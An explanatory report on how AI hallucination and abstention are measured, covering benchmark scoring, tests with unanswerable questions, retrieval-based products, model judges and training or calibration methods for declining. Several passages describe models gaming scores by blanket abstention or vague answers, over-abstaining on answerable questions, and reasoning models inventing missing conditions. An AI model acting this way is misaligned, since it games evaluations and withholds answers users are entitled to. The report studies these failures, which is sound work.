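A few days later, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gave Carbon a much lower rate than the 11% Artificial Analysis had reported. The 4.2% figure is close to Argon's 4%, so the article may have confused the two models. It is also close to the share of all questions that Carbon answered wrongly, about 4.6%. Artificial Analysis runs the test, so its figure is the one to use.

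Voss also says that xAI's Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of questions in AA-Omniscience data. If that figure is the benchmark's hallucination rate, it is a share of only the questions Grok did not answer correctly. The article compares it with rates of 3% to 7% from a test in which models summarise documents. That test counts faulty summaries as a share of all summaries, so the two sets of numbers measure different things.

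### How to get a good score without being useful

Guessing at every question maximises accuracy, as the previous section explained. Accuracy when attempted can reward declining too often, because a model could answer only the question it was surest of, decline the other 5,999 and score 100%.

A model can also get a hallucination rate of 0% by declining every question. The measure rewards over-abstention even when it prevents no errors, because each withheld correct answer counts as an abstention in the denominator. If Fable 5.1 had withheld 1,000 of its correct answers on the original test, it would have made the same number of errors, but its hallucination rate would have fallen from 73% to 48%.

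Vague answers may also help. A partially correct answer counts in the denominator but not as an error, so rounding 24.8 to 25 is safer than stating a precise figure that might be wrong. The grader limits this tactic by marking some incomplete answers as incorrect.

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues listed MiniCPM5-1B at the top of the original leaderboard, with a hallucination rate of 1%. The next-lowest rate was 12%. The model's name indicates about one billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, and leading models have far more. When the leaderboard launched, accuracy tended to rise with size among models whose parameter counts were public. MiniCPM5-1B therefore probably knew few of the answers and declined nearly all the other questions. It resists hallucination well but is little use to someone who needs an answer.

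The net score is harder to exploit because withholding a correct answer loses a point. Its weakness is that a program that replied "I don't know" to all 6,000 questions would score 0, which would have put it in fourth place at launch, when only three of the 36 models scored above 0. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

There is a case for ranking a program that always abstains fourth. If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, a model that is wrong more often than it is right is worse than no model. But the ranking also depends on how hard the questions are. Artificial Analysis chose questions that leading models found difficult, which lowered their scores, while a program that always abstains would score 0 on any set. With easier questions, more models would have beaten the program without being any more reliable.

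Jackson and colleagues suggest reducing the penalty to 0.5 in a future version. All four models in the launch table would then have scored above 0, from about 5 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 20 for Claude 4.1 Opus. But models could raise their expected score by answering whenever their confidence was above 33%, including with guesses that would be wrong almost two times out of three. The lower penalty would also put Fable 5.1 and Carbon almost level on version 1.1, with their order depending on rounding.

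No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Publishing the shares of correct, partially correct, wrong and declined answers would let readers apply their own penalty. Accuracy and net score together come close to giving this breakdown, but they don't separate declined answers from partially correct ones.

### Why the Intelligence Index uses two weights

Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score for each model. AA-Omniscience has been part of it since January 2026. The index gives separate weights to accuracy and to the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate) instead of using the net score.

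In January, accuracy and non-hallucination each had a weight of 6.25% in the Artificial Analysis index, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the weights to 8% for accuracy and 4% for non-hallucination. In September it raised them to 10% and 5%, and they stayed the same in version 5.0 in October.

The June announcement lists the weights but gives no reason for the split. One plausible reason for using both measures is that a model can raise its accuracy by guessing and its non-hallucination rate by abstaining, so combining them limits the benefit of either tactic. Another is that separate weights let Artificial Analysis decide how much knowledge counts relative to avoiding errors, whereas in the net score one error always cancels one correct answer.

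The change from equal weights to two-to-one in favor of accuracy also reduced the reward for abstaining. A program that always abstains gets nothing for accuracy and full marks for non-hallucination. Under the January weights, it would have earned 6.25 points out of 12.5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, would have earned only 4.1, even though it had the highest net score at the time. Claude Opus 4.5, with 43% and 58%, would have earned 5.3. Under the current weights, the program that always abstains would earn 5 points out of 15, compared with 6.0 for Gemini 3 Pro and 6.4 for Claude Opus 4.5. Under either set of weights, such a program would do badly on the whole index because it would fail the other tests.

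Splitting the measures can lower a model's index score even when the model knows more and makes no more mistakes. The net score avoids this problem. In the earlier case, Fable 5.1 correctly answers all 539 questions on which it had abstained or been partially correct, and it makes no new errors. Its net score rises from 43 to 52, but its contribution to the index under the current weights falls from 8.1 points to 7.6 because its hallucination rate goes to 100%. Using wrong answers as a share of all questions for the second component would fix this, since learning a new answer would not change that share.

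Artificial Analysis uses a different method for long pieces of work. In its version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, a task scores zero if the finished document contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. Failing to produce the document would presumably score zero too, so an agent that doubts one of its facts can't score lower by submitting the work than by declining. The rule does reward checking the document carefully.

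The non-hallucination rate also has a 5% weight in an index for finance work, where Artificial Analysis describes it as "avoiding fabricated figures or citations". AA-Omniscience tests this only from memory, so a high rate shows that a model tends not to make up an answer it can't recall. It doesn't show how the model handles an incomplete document. If an analyst gives the model a quarterly report with a page missing, for example, it may take a plausible number for the wrong period from the remaining pages.

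## How can a test tell whether a model declines at the right time?

To tell whether a model declines at the right time, a tester needs some questions that the model should answer and some that it should decline, and has to know which are which. A count of abstentions alone doesn't show how many were justified.

If a test contains only questions a model should decline, a model that declines everything will pass. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) gave three older OpenAI models 100 questions with no source text and counted every reply except an abstention as a hallucination, so a program that always printed "ABSTAIN" would have scored 100%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored 100% when the prompt told them to abstain if they lacked evidence. But on another set, which included ten answerable questions, the same kind of instruction led each model to decline one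 of the ten, an error the 100-question test couldn't detect.

Some models learn to decline everything. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained a small network to cross a maze. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal, 0.4 for going to a safe square that was easy to reach, and nothing for hitting a wall or running out of time. Under two standard training methods, it soon went to the safe square every time. One of these methods could also make a language model that was learning mathematics always abstain.

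In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by asking each question twice. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each with one version that includes the right answer and another that replaces it with a wrong one. Both versions include the option "I abstain from answering". The table shows four of the eight models they tested, with an imaginary program for comparison. The last column is the share of all responses that were right, counting an abstention as right only when the right answer was missing.

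| Model | Abstained, answer present | Abstained, answer missing | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 33% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 30% |
| Program that always abstains | 100% | 100% | 50% |

A test has to report how often a model abstains when there is a right option separately from how often it abstains when there is none. Astra looks far better than the other models on questions with no right option, but it also abstained on most questions that had one, and removing the right answer raised its abstention rate by only 11 percentage points. The average rise across the eight models was 5 points, and the rise was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1. The overall score is also misleading, because the program that always abstains would beat seven of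 the eight models.

Even then, "answerable" means only that the right answer is among the options, and the model may not know which one it is. The published figures imply that Sol, which almost never abstained, chose correctly on about 57% of the answerable questions. A model that doesn't know the answer can't tell whether it is missing from the options, so it may sensibly abstain on both versions. Astra answered only 37% of the answerable questions, but about nine in ten of those answers were correct, so some of its caution was justified. If Astra could have matched Sol's 57%, though, it also missed right answers to more than a fifth of the answerable questions by abstaining.

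### Ways to build a question that a model should decline

AA-Omniscience treats the very hard questions that a model fails as the ones it should have declined. This tests whether a model admits the limits of its memory, but the set of questions differs from model to model. Other tests use questions that nobody can answer, such as those about future events or unsolved problems. Every model should decline these until the answer becomes known, but their topics make them easy to recognise as unanswerable. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports near-perfect results on one such set.

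A tester can also give the model a document with the needed evidence removed. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that require several facts and leaves out one of the supporting documents. This resembles the analyst's file with the missing income statement. The test is harder when the remaining text suggests a false answer. In one case from *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), the text says that a migrant to the UK must pay a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement to care. It doesn't say what the surcharge pays for, so the answer "healthcare is then free for all of you" is plausible but unsupported.

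A model may still answer from memory after a fact is removed from the document. Kirichenko and colleagues rejected one set of web-search questions because many could be answered without the accompanying text. Whether an answer from memory is an error depends on the instructions. When Mohammadi simply gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the reference material, it made unsupported claims about 71% of the points that the material didn't cover. Adding one sentence that told it to answer only from the material and to say what was missing reduced this to zero. The same sentence reduced the rate for the small Llama 3.1 8B from 90% to 6%, but that model also began to withhold 7% of the points that the material did cover. Tests that remove facts from a document therefore partly measure how well a model follows an instruction to ignore what it remembers.

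Deleting a condition from a question makes memorized answers less useful to the model. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog owner has a prescription for 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. They built similar items from mathematics and science tests by deleting everything before the final question. A subtler method deletes a single quantity. Each item has an answerable version of similar difficulty, so the tester can see whether the model notices the gap. However, deleting all the context can leave a fragment that few users would send, and when an everyday question lacks only a detail, a reasonable assumption may fill the gap. People miss gaps too. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 83 participants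 identified answerable questions more reliably than unanswerable ones.

Questions with false premises test whether a model will contradict the user more than whether it will admit ignorance. If a user asks whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds, the best reply is that leopards don't have wings, and the model needs knowledge to say so. The habit of correcting premises causes errors when a premise sounds false only because it is new.

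*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) includes questions about events after the models' training. The benchmark has 700 answerable questions about the video game Minecraft and 300 about features that its wiki documented only after March 31, 2025. The models could search the wiki only as it stood on that date. One question asked how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the item first appeared on the wiki in July 2025. Qwen3 32B replied that the item didn't exist and would therefore provide 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and don't count it as an abstention, because the model had no basis for saying that the item didn't exist.

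Questions about recent events make good tests because a model can't have learned the answers, but this stops being true once newer models are trained on those events. Thakur and colleagues therefore check whether models can answer the 300 questions from memory, and they can rebuild the test with a later date. One part of AbstentionBench uses questions whose answers changed between October and December 2024. A model trained since then may know the new answers, but under the original labels it would still be marked wrong for giving them.

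### AbstentionBench and reasoning models

Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta combined 20 datasets into a benchmark with both answerable questions and more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. The questions cover unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective matters, missing context and unclear intent. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined to answer. Among the 20 models they tested in 2025, recall ranged from near-perfect on questions with no known answer to almost zero on medical questions without the patient's details. Larger Llama models did no better on average than smaller ones.

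In the best-known study, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were made from. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. These two abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models, and they abstained less even on mathematics and science questions. They often invented a condition missing from the question and solved the resulting problem. Sometimes they expressed doubt in their working but not in their final answer. When s1.1 had more room to reason, its accuracy rose, but it abstained less or just as often. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the training is responsible because it rewards only correct final answers.

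These were two open models from early 2025, and later results are mixed. In September 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues compared reasoning and ordinary versions of open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The ordinary versions were better at declining unanswerable questions than at answering answerable ones, while the reasoning versions were worse at declining, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. The reasoning models usually identified the missing information in the first quarter of their reasoning but kept going. Long reasoning doesn't have to make models worse at declining, though. When Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small models with a reward that discouraged continuing after finding a gap, abstention performance rose by 14.7% on average and the models could still answer the answerable questions.

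For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the effect of more reasoning depends on the task. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests planning for robots, GPT-5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning levels. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini correctly left working code alone 61.5% of the time at low reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest, but the difference was not statistically significant.

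Thakur and colleagues tested 13 models with reasoning switched on and off. Without access to the wiki, reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in eight models and significantly increased it in none. However, many of the lost abstentions had become premise denials, and this result changed when Thakur and colleagues counted those denials as abstentions. With the wiki, the effect of reasoning varied.

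Wilcox and colleagues ran all eight of their models at high reasoning effort. When the right answer was present, the models abstained 0% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. Recent reasoning models can abstain often, but few of these eight could detect when the right answer was missing.

### Three commercial systems and 18 missing answers

In August 2026, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires tested three products, from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai, that answer questions from a customer's documents (*Why RAGs Hallucinate*, 2026). They took 1,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection from SimpleQA, and collected one web document for each. They then loaded the same 1,000 documents into each product.

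A check showed that the answers to 18 questions weren't in the documents, because the source pages didn't include them. Do Rosario and colleagues left these gaps in to see whether the systems would decline to answer. They asked every question three times, so each system had 54 trials on the questions with missing answers. A system lost 4 points for each wrong answer (L = 4), which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%. It also lost 4 points for any answer to one of the 18 questions, even if the answer was true. The researchers didn't tell the systems about the scoring.

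| System | Accuracy | Abstained | Accuracy when attempted | Absent-answer trials answered | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-5.4) | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% (12) | 0.862 |
| Google (Gemini 3 Flash) | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% (53) | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% (9) | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4 without documents | 28.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% | not applicable | −1.933 |

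The three products were about equally accurate when they attempted an answer, but they responded very differently when the answer was missing. Google's system answered in all but one of the 54 trials. The CustomGPT.ai system declined most often but had the lowest score of the three, although the difference between its score and Google's wasn't statistically significant.

The reason is how often each system declined the other 982 questions, whose answers were in the documents. CustomGPT.ai's system declined 289 times, in about 10% of those trials. OpenAI's system declined in about 2%, based on the published totals, yet it declined nearly as often as CustomGPT.ai's when the answer was missing. In 258 of CustomGPT.ai's 289 cases, its search had returned no sources, so it was reasonable for the model to decline, but the user still didn't get an answer that was in the documents.

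The rule against correct answers from memory has a large effect on the scores. Of Google's 53 answers to the absent-answer questions, 33 were true, compared with 6 of OpenAI's 12 and 6 of CustomGPT.ai's 9. The next table gives the published scores at four penalties, then the scores if each of those true answers had earned a point.

| Penalty L | OpenAI | Google | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.925 → 0.929 | 0.916 → 0.938 | 0.840 → 0.844 |
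| 2 | 0.904 → 0.910 | 0.875 → 0.908 | 0.815 → 0.821 |
| 4 | 0.862 → 0.872 | 0.793 → 0.848 | 0.767 → 0.777 |
| 9 | 0.757 → 0.777 | 0.588 → 0.698 | 0.645 → 0.665 |

According to do Rosario and colleagues, OpenAI's system leads at every penalty, and CustomGPT.ai's overtakes Google's at L = 9. Without the rule, Google's system leads at L = 1, is almost level with OpenAI's at L = 2, and stays ahead of CustomGPT.ai's at every penalty.

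There is a good argument for the rule, since companies usually buy such systems to get grounded answers. Google's system was also right only 62% of the time on these questions, well below the 80% threshold, so answering them lowered its score at L = 4 even without the rule. But the rule combines false and ungrounded answers in one number. Separate figures would let a buyer decide how much each matters. On private documents, where a system like Google's can't answer from memory, Do Rosario and colleagues expect it to invent more, but they didn't test this.

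All three authors are affiliated with CustomGPT.ai, which they disclose. They published the logs, and their own product comes last of the three products on the main score they report. Still, the rule about answers from memory improves their product's position relative to Google's.

Eighteen questions is also a very small sample. Counting each question once, CustomGPT.ai's system answered 3 and OpenAI's answered 4, which is no evidence of a real difference. The published margins of error are calculated as if the 54 trials were independent, but they are the same 18 questions repeated, so the true uncertainty is larger. The gap between Google's system and the other two is still too wide to be explained by that uncertainty.

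The prompts also differed. The OpenAI and Google systems were told to rely on the documents and given a set phrase for declining. CustomGPT.ai's platform doesn't accept such a message with each question, so its system never received the instruction to decline. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a stronger instruction to abstain raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success on unanswerable questions about images from 1% to 42%. With the same instruction as the others, CustomGPT.ai's system might have answered even fewer of the 18 questions, but it might also have declined more of the other questions. The difference in prompts doesn't explain Google's result, since its system had the instruction and answered anyway.

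### Who decides that a reply is an abstention?

When the file lacks the figure, tests differ in how they grade the earlier hedged reply, "Probably about $410 million, but check the filing". Under Kirichenko and colleagues' grading instructions, a reply with a sufficient caveat can count as an abstention. For facts that change over time, this includes an approximate answer with a disclaimer. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) instead counts a concrete answer as an answer even if the model hedges. Mohammadi would count the reply as an unsupported claim, because a hedge doesn't cancel a claim. The first rule makes a model that hedges everything look resistant to hallucination. Mohammadi's rule suits financial figures better, because someone may copy the $410 million into a spreadsheet without the caveat.

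Tests with several steps have a similar problem. *AgentAbstain* (2026) counts an agent as abstaining if it blocks the problematic step but completes the safe ones.

Language models do most of this grading, and testers compare a sample of their labels with human ones.

| Test | Agreement with people | Typical disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AgentAbstain | 196 of 200 | the judge saw an abstention, people didn't |
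| DeclineCraft | 96% of 70 | an admission of ignorance followed by a premise denial |
| AbstentionBench | 88% | not given |
| Over-Searching | 84 of 100 | in 10 of 16 cases, the judge saw an abstention and the annotator didn't |
| Mohammadi | 20 of 30 | a supported answer with a small unsupported addition |

In AgentAbstain and *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, the judges labeled responses as abstentions more often than people did, which makes models look more cautious than they are. In AbstentionBench, the judge's prompt includes a label stating whether the question calls for an abstention, with a warning that the label may be unreliable. If the judge relies on the label anyway, the results could make models seem better at declining the right questions than they are. Inspect Evals' *AbstentionBench*, a public version of the test, still defaults to the original judge,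 the small Llama 3.1 8B.

Agreement under one set of rules does not reliably predict agreement under another. Mohammadi first compared the judge's labels with his own using simple categories, and they agreed on 28 of 30. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.89. He then added a category for answers that are supported but include an unsupported addition, and kappa on a new sample fell to 0.45. Some of the disagreements were his own mistakes. The difficult cases include answers that claim more than the source does, such as "No" when the source states only that many job sites prohibit bots.

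Changing the judge can also change whether one model looks better than another. In Mohammadi's test, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, Haiku's answers beat Llama's by 10 percentage points on the share of points handled correctly. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the same answers showed no clear difference. The test has only 30 cases and one human grader, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

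The three judges that do Rosario and colleagues used came from different companies and were unanimous on 98.9% of gradings. But they graded only whether attempted answers were right. A single small model, GPT-5.4 nano, had already classified each reply as an attempt or an abstention. The main finding depends on that classification, which the 98.9% agreement doesn't cover.

That step failed during the trial runs when the classifier stopped working without an error message. The backup rule would have scored every abstention as a wrong answer. Do Rosario and colleagues found and fixed the fault before the main run. If they had missed it, the systems would have lost 4 points for each abstention. CustomGPT.ai's score would have fallen from 0.77 to about 0.32 and OpenAI's from 0.86 to about 0.73, and Google's system, which almost never declined, would have come first.

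## Must a model answer fewer questions in order to invent less?

A model must answer fewer questions to invent less if its answers and its confidence in them stay the same. In that case, the only way to remove wrong answers is to withhold them, which usually means withholding some right answers too. But a model that gets more answers right, or whose confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones, can make fewer errors without answering fewer questions.

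Selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its confidence is above a cut-off, makes the difference measurable. The idea is older than language models. C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in papers published in 1957 and 1970, starting with machines that recognise printed characters. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener set out a theory of selective classification in 2010, and Yonatan Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep neural networks in 2017.

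### The risk-coverage curve

Suppose the analyst asks for ten figures and the model attaches a confidence to each answer. Six answers are right and four are wrong. The table lists the answers from most to least confident. The last two columns give the coverage and the selective risk (the error rate among the answers given) if the system gives only the answers down to that row.

| Answer | Confidence | Result | Coverage | Selective risk |
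|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | right | 10% | 0% |
| B | 0.94 | right | 20% | 0% |
| C | 0.90 | right | 30% | 0% |
| D | 0.86 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| E | 0.81 | right | 50% | 20% |
| F | 0.74 | right | 60% | 17% |
| G | 0.66 | wrong | 70% | 29% |
| H | 0.58 | right | 80% | 25% |
| I | 0.45 | wrong | 90% | 33% |
| J | 0.30 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk-coverage curve. The curve stays at 0% until D is included, jumps to 25%, falls to 17%, then climbs to 40% at the right end, where the system answers everything. With thousands of answers, the jumps are smaller and the curve usually rises from left to right.

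A cut-off of 0.70 lets through six answers, one of them wrong. Raising it to 0.88, another point on the same curve, removes that error but also two correct answers, E and F.

A better confidence signal might put the same ten answers, unchanged, in the order A, B, C, E, F, D, H, G, I, J. The system could then give five answers without an error, up from three. With one error allowed, it could give seven answers instead of six, which raises coverage from 60% to 70% and lowers risk from 17% to 14%.

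Ranking answers doesn't correct them, so both curves end at 40%. They would end lower only if the model had more knowledge. If it had answered J correctly, for example, both would end at 30%.

Researchers compare whole curves by the area underneath, which is roughly the average risk over all levels of coverage. In the example, it is 18.9% for the first ranking and 12.9% for the second. A perfect ranking, with all four wrong answers last, would still score 11.3%. The first ranking exceeds that by 7.6 points and the second by 1.7.

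A stricter cut-off for answering never adds right answers, so one quick check, which needs no curve, is whether right answers increased. GPT-6 Astra gave more right answers on AA-Omniscience than its predecessor and far fewer wrong ones, so caution alone can't explain the change.

### Training a model to abstain

Reinforcement learning can train a model to abstain. The model responds to questions with known answers, a program scores each response, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. One such method, TruthRL, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Reinforced Hesitation, the method in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trains a separate model for each of several wrong-answer penalties. He, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that a fixed penalty sets a single confidence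 threshold for answering. Under TruthRL's scoring, answering earns more on average than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) fixed the score at 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward, r, for "I don't know". They trained two small models, Granite (2 billion parameters) and Qwen (4 billion), on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Answering scores higher on average than abstaining when the probability p of being right is above (1 + r)/2, which gives the thresholds in the second column. The other columns show the percentages of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined.

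| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

At the highest reward for declining, Granite declined every question, although it could get nearly half of them right. This is the most extreme form of over-abstention, but with a threshold of 65%, it is the best choice for a model that is right 49% of the time and can't tell which of its answers are right. Granite had some ability to tell, since 71% of the answers it still gave with a reward of 0 were right. Reaching that accuracy meant giving up about 34 right answers per 100 questions.

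Qwen seems to do better when only its trained versions are compared. Between the lowest and highest rewards, its wrong answers fell by 29 per 100 questions and its right answers by about 13. But compared with the untrained model, the version with the highest reward gave 17 fewer wrong answers and 17 fewer right ones, so its net score was no higher. The version with a reward of 0 made as many errors as the untrained model and got about ten fewer questions right. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so a ten-point difference could be chance, but these results don't suggest that training improved Qwen's trade-off between right and wrong answers.

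They also tried teaching Granite to abstain before reinforcement learning. In one version, they replaced a random 30% of the training answers with "I don't know", which gets a model used to abstaining but doesn't teach it when to abstain. At a reward of −0.25, this version declined 21% of the medical questions instead of 7%. Its right and wrong answers fell by almost the same amount (7.4 and 6.4 points), so about half of the answers it gave were still right.

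In another version, "I don't know" replaced only the answers that Granite had got wrong, which ought to work better. On a set of hard mathematics problems, with a reward of −0.5, that model got 21% right and 34% wrong and declined 44%. A model trained with reinforcement learning alone, with a reward of −0.25, never abstained and got 66% right and 34% wrong. It made as many errors as the first model, but it had learned more mathematics and gave three times as many right answers. Granite had got half the problems wrong before training, so reinforcement learning alone cut its errors by about a third with no loss of coverage.

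### One model that follows a stated target

If the penalty for a wrong answer is fixed during training, an analyst who needs 90% reliability and a colleague content with 50% would need different models. The alternative is to train a single model to follow a reliability target stated in the prompt. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, put a random target p in each training prompt and deducted p/(1 − p) points for a wrong answer, but the trained model did not adjust its answers to the target. *Honesty over Accuracy* argued that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every level of risk.

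He and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, found a simpler cause in the arithmetic of GRPO, the training algorithm. GRPO has the model respond to the same question several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight responses are wrong and four are abstentions, which get 0. At a target of 50%, a wrong answer gets −1, so the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. At a target of 90%, a wrong answer gets −9, so the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5. After the division, a wrong answer counts as −1 and an abstention as +1 in both cases, so the target makes no difference. It affects the result only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

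The RLEC method leaves out the division. Without it, the penalties at high targets become so large that they destabilise training, so RLEC multiplies every reward by (1 − p)^b and raises b from 0 to 1 during training. At the end, the reward is 1 − p for a right answer and −p for a wrong one. Since the same factor applies to every reward at a given target, answering still has a positive expected reward exactly when the chance of being right is above p.

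He et al. trained two Qwen models on 30,000 questions and tested them on eight benchmarks. When they raised the stated target from 10% to 90%, the 4-billion-parameter model's abstentions rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Versions trained with TruthRL, Explicit Risk Thresholding or ordinary right-or-wrong rewards hardly responded to the change in target. Moon found that small models ignored a stated threshold, but these results show that they can learn to use one.

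But 81% is still short of 90%, and the shortfall was largest where the model knew least. On SimpleQA-Verified, it could answer only about 5% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted missed the target by an average of 38 percentage points, and the targets averaged only 45%. On AA-Omniscience, the larger, 30-billion-parameter model scored −0.015 under the final reward rule, averaged over all targets. Ordinary training gave −0.198, so RLEC brought the score most of the way to 0, which is what the model would have scored by declining every question.

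RLEC gives the user control over the cut-off but does not seem to improve the ranking. In a comparison by He and colleagues, the alternative was RLCR, which trains a model to state its confidence with each answer and then uses an outside rule to withhold answers whose confidence is below the target. The larger model's risk-coverage curves were close under the two methods, with RLEC slightly better when all questions were weighted equally and slightly worse when all benchmarks were. RLEC could reach lower coverage, and so lower risk, than RLCR. It did not add to the model's knowledge, since the model got 64.1% right when told to answer everything, compared with 64.0% after ordinary training.

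On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, low targets removed many wrong answers and almost no right ones. Raising the target further began to remove right answers too, though more slowly than wrong ones.

### Choosing a cut-off that bounds the error rate

Calibration methods leave the model as it is. They use questions with known answers to choose a cut-off that keeps the error rate of accepted answers below a limit. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, do this in three steps:

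1. For each possible cut-off, count how many calibration answers pass it (m) and how many of those are wrong (w).
2. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. If 10 of 200 accepted answers are wrong, the observed rate is 5%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 8%.
3. Choose the most permissive cut-off at which the bound, there and at every stricter cut-off, is within the limit.

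If α is the limit, t the chosen cut-off and R(t) the true error rate of the answers that pass it, the aim is:

P(R(t) ≤ α) ≥ 0.95

Under the bound, a cut-off needs at least 29 accepted calibration answers to support a limit of 10%, and at least 59 to support a limit of 5%, even if none of those answers is wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested COIN on two sets of questions with five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The average error rate stayed below the limit. They report the share of right answers kept after the cut-off rather than coverage. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and an error limit of 15%, COIN kept 85% of the right answers to a set of common-sense questions, while an earlier method kept about 49%. At a limit of 19%, COIN kept all of them.

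*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026), a successor to COIN, reports coverage figures for two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages. The first two columns below are the paper's averages. The other columns are calculated from those averages, so they are approximate. The last column compares each row with the one above it.

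| Error limit | Coverage | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Right answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 70 | 30 | – |
| 25% | 78.6% | 60 | 19 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 64.1% | 52 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 15% | 46.2% | 40 | 7 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 28.4% | 26 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 5% | 11.6% | 11 | 0.5 | 6.9 |

As the error limit gets stricter, the system must withhold more right answers for each further error it avoids. Tightening the limit from 10% to 5% withholds about seven right answers for each error avoided, so it is worthwhile only if an error does more than seven times as much harm as a right answer does good. At a 5% limit, the system answers about one question in nine and so loses most of its usefulness. In 16% of trials, no cut-off met that limit, and the system declined every question.

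Lin and Dong compared several ways of setting the cut-off at a limit of 15%, using the same answers and the same uncertainty scores. On CoQA, averaged over the two models:

| Method | Coverage | Error rate | Trials over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| COIN's bound | 39% | 12.4% | 2.5% |
| Lin and Dong | 46% | 14.3% | 12.5% |
| LEC, another successor to COIN | 50% | 14.8% | 25.5% |
| No safety margin | 59% | 16.4% | 64% |

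Coverage and errors rise together down the table because only the cut-off changes, so a buyer who reads only the coverage column would miss the increase in errors. COIN's successors answer more questions because they leave a smaller margin below the error limit. Lin and Dong state that their method is guaranteed to respect that limit only as the calibration set grows very large.

More calibration data helps. Increasing the number of labelled questions from 100 to 1,500 raised the coverage of Lin and Dong's method on CoQA from 31% to 48% and reduced the share of trials that went over the limit from 26% to 12%.

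### When future questions are different

All of these methods assume that future questions resemble the calibration set. Salem and colleagues tested what happens when they don't, using school science questions and a 10% limit on the error rate. They set a single cut-off on an equal mix of easy, medium and hard questions, using the same kind of bound as COIN, then tested it on a set in which half the questions were hard. For Qwen3-4B, the error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials, compared with 11% when the mix stayed the same.

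They had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which might have produced the result artificially. When they used another model's scores instead, Qwen3-4B still went over the limit in 31% of trials.

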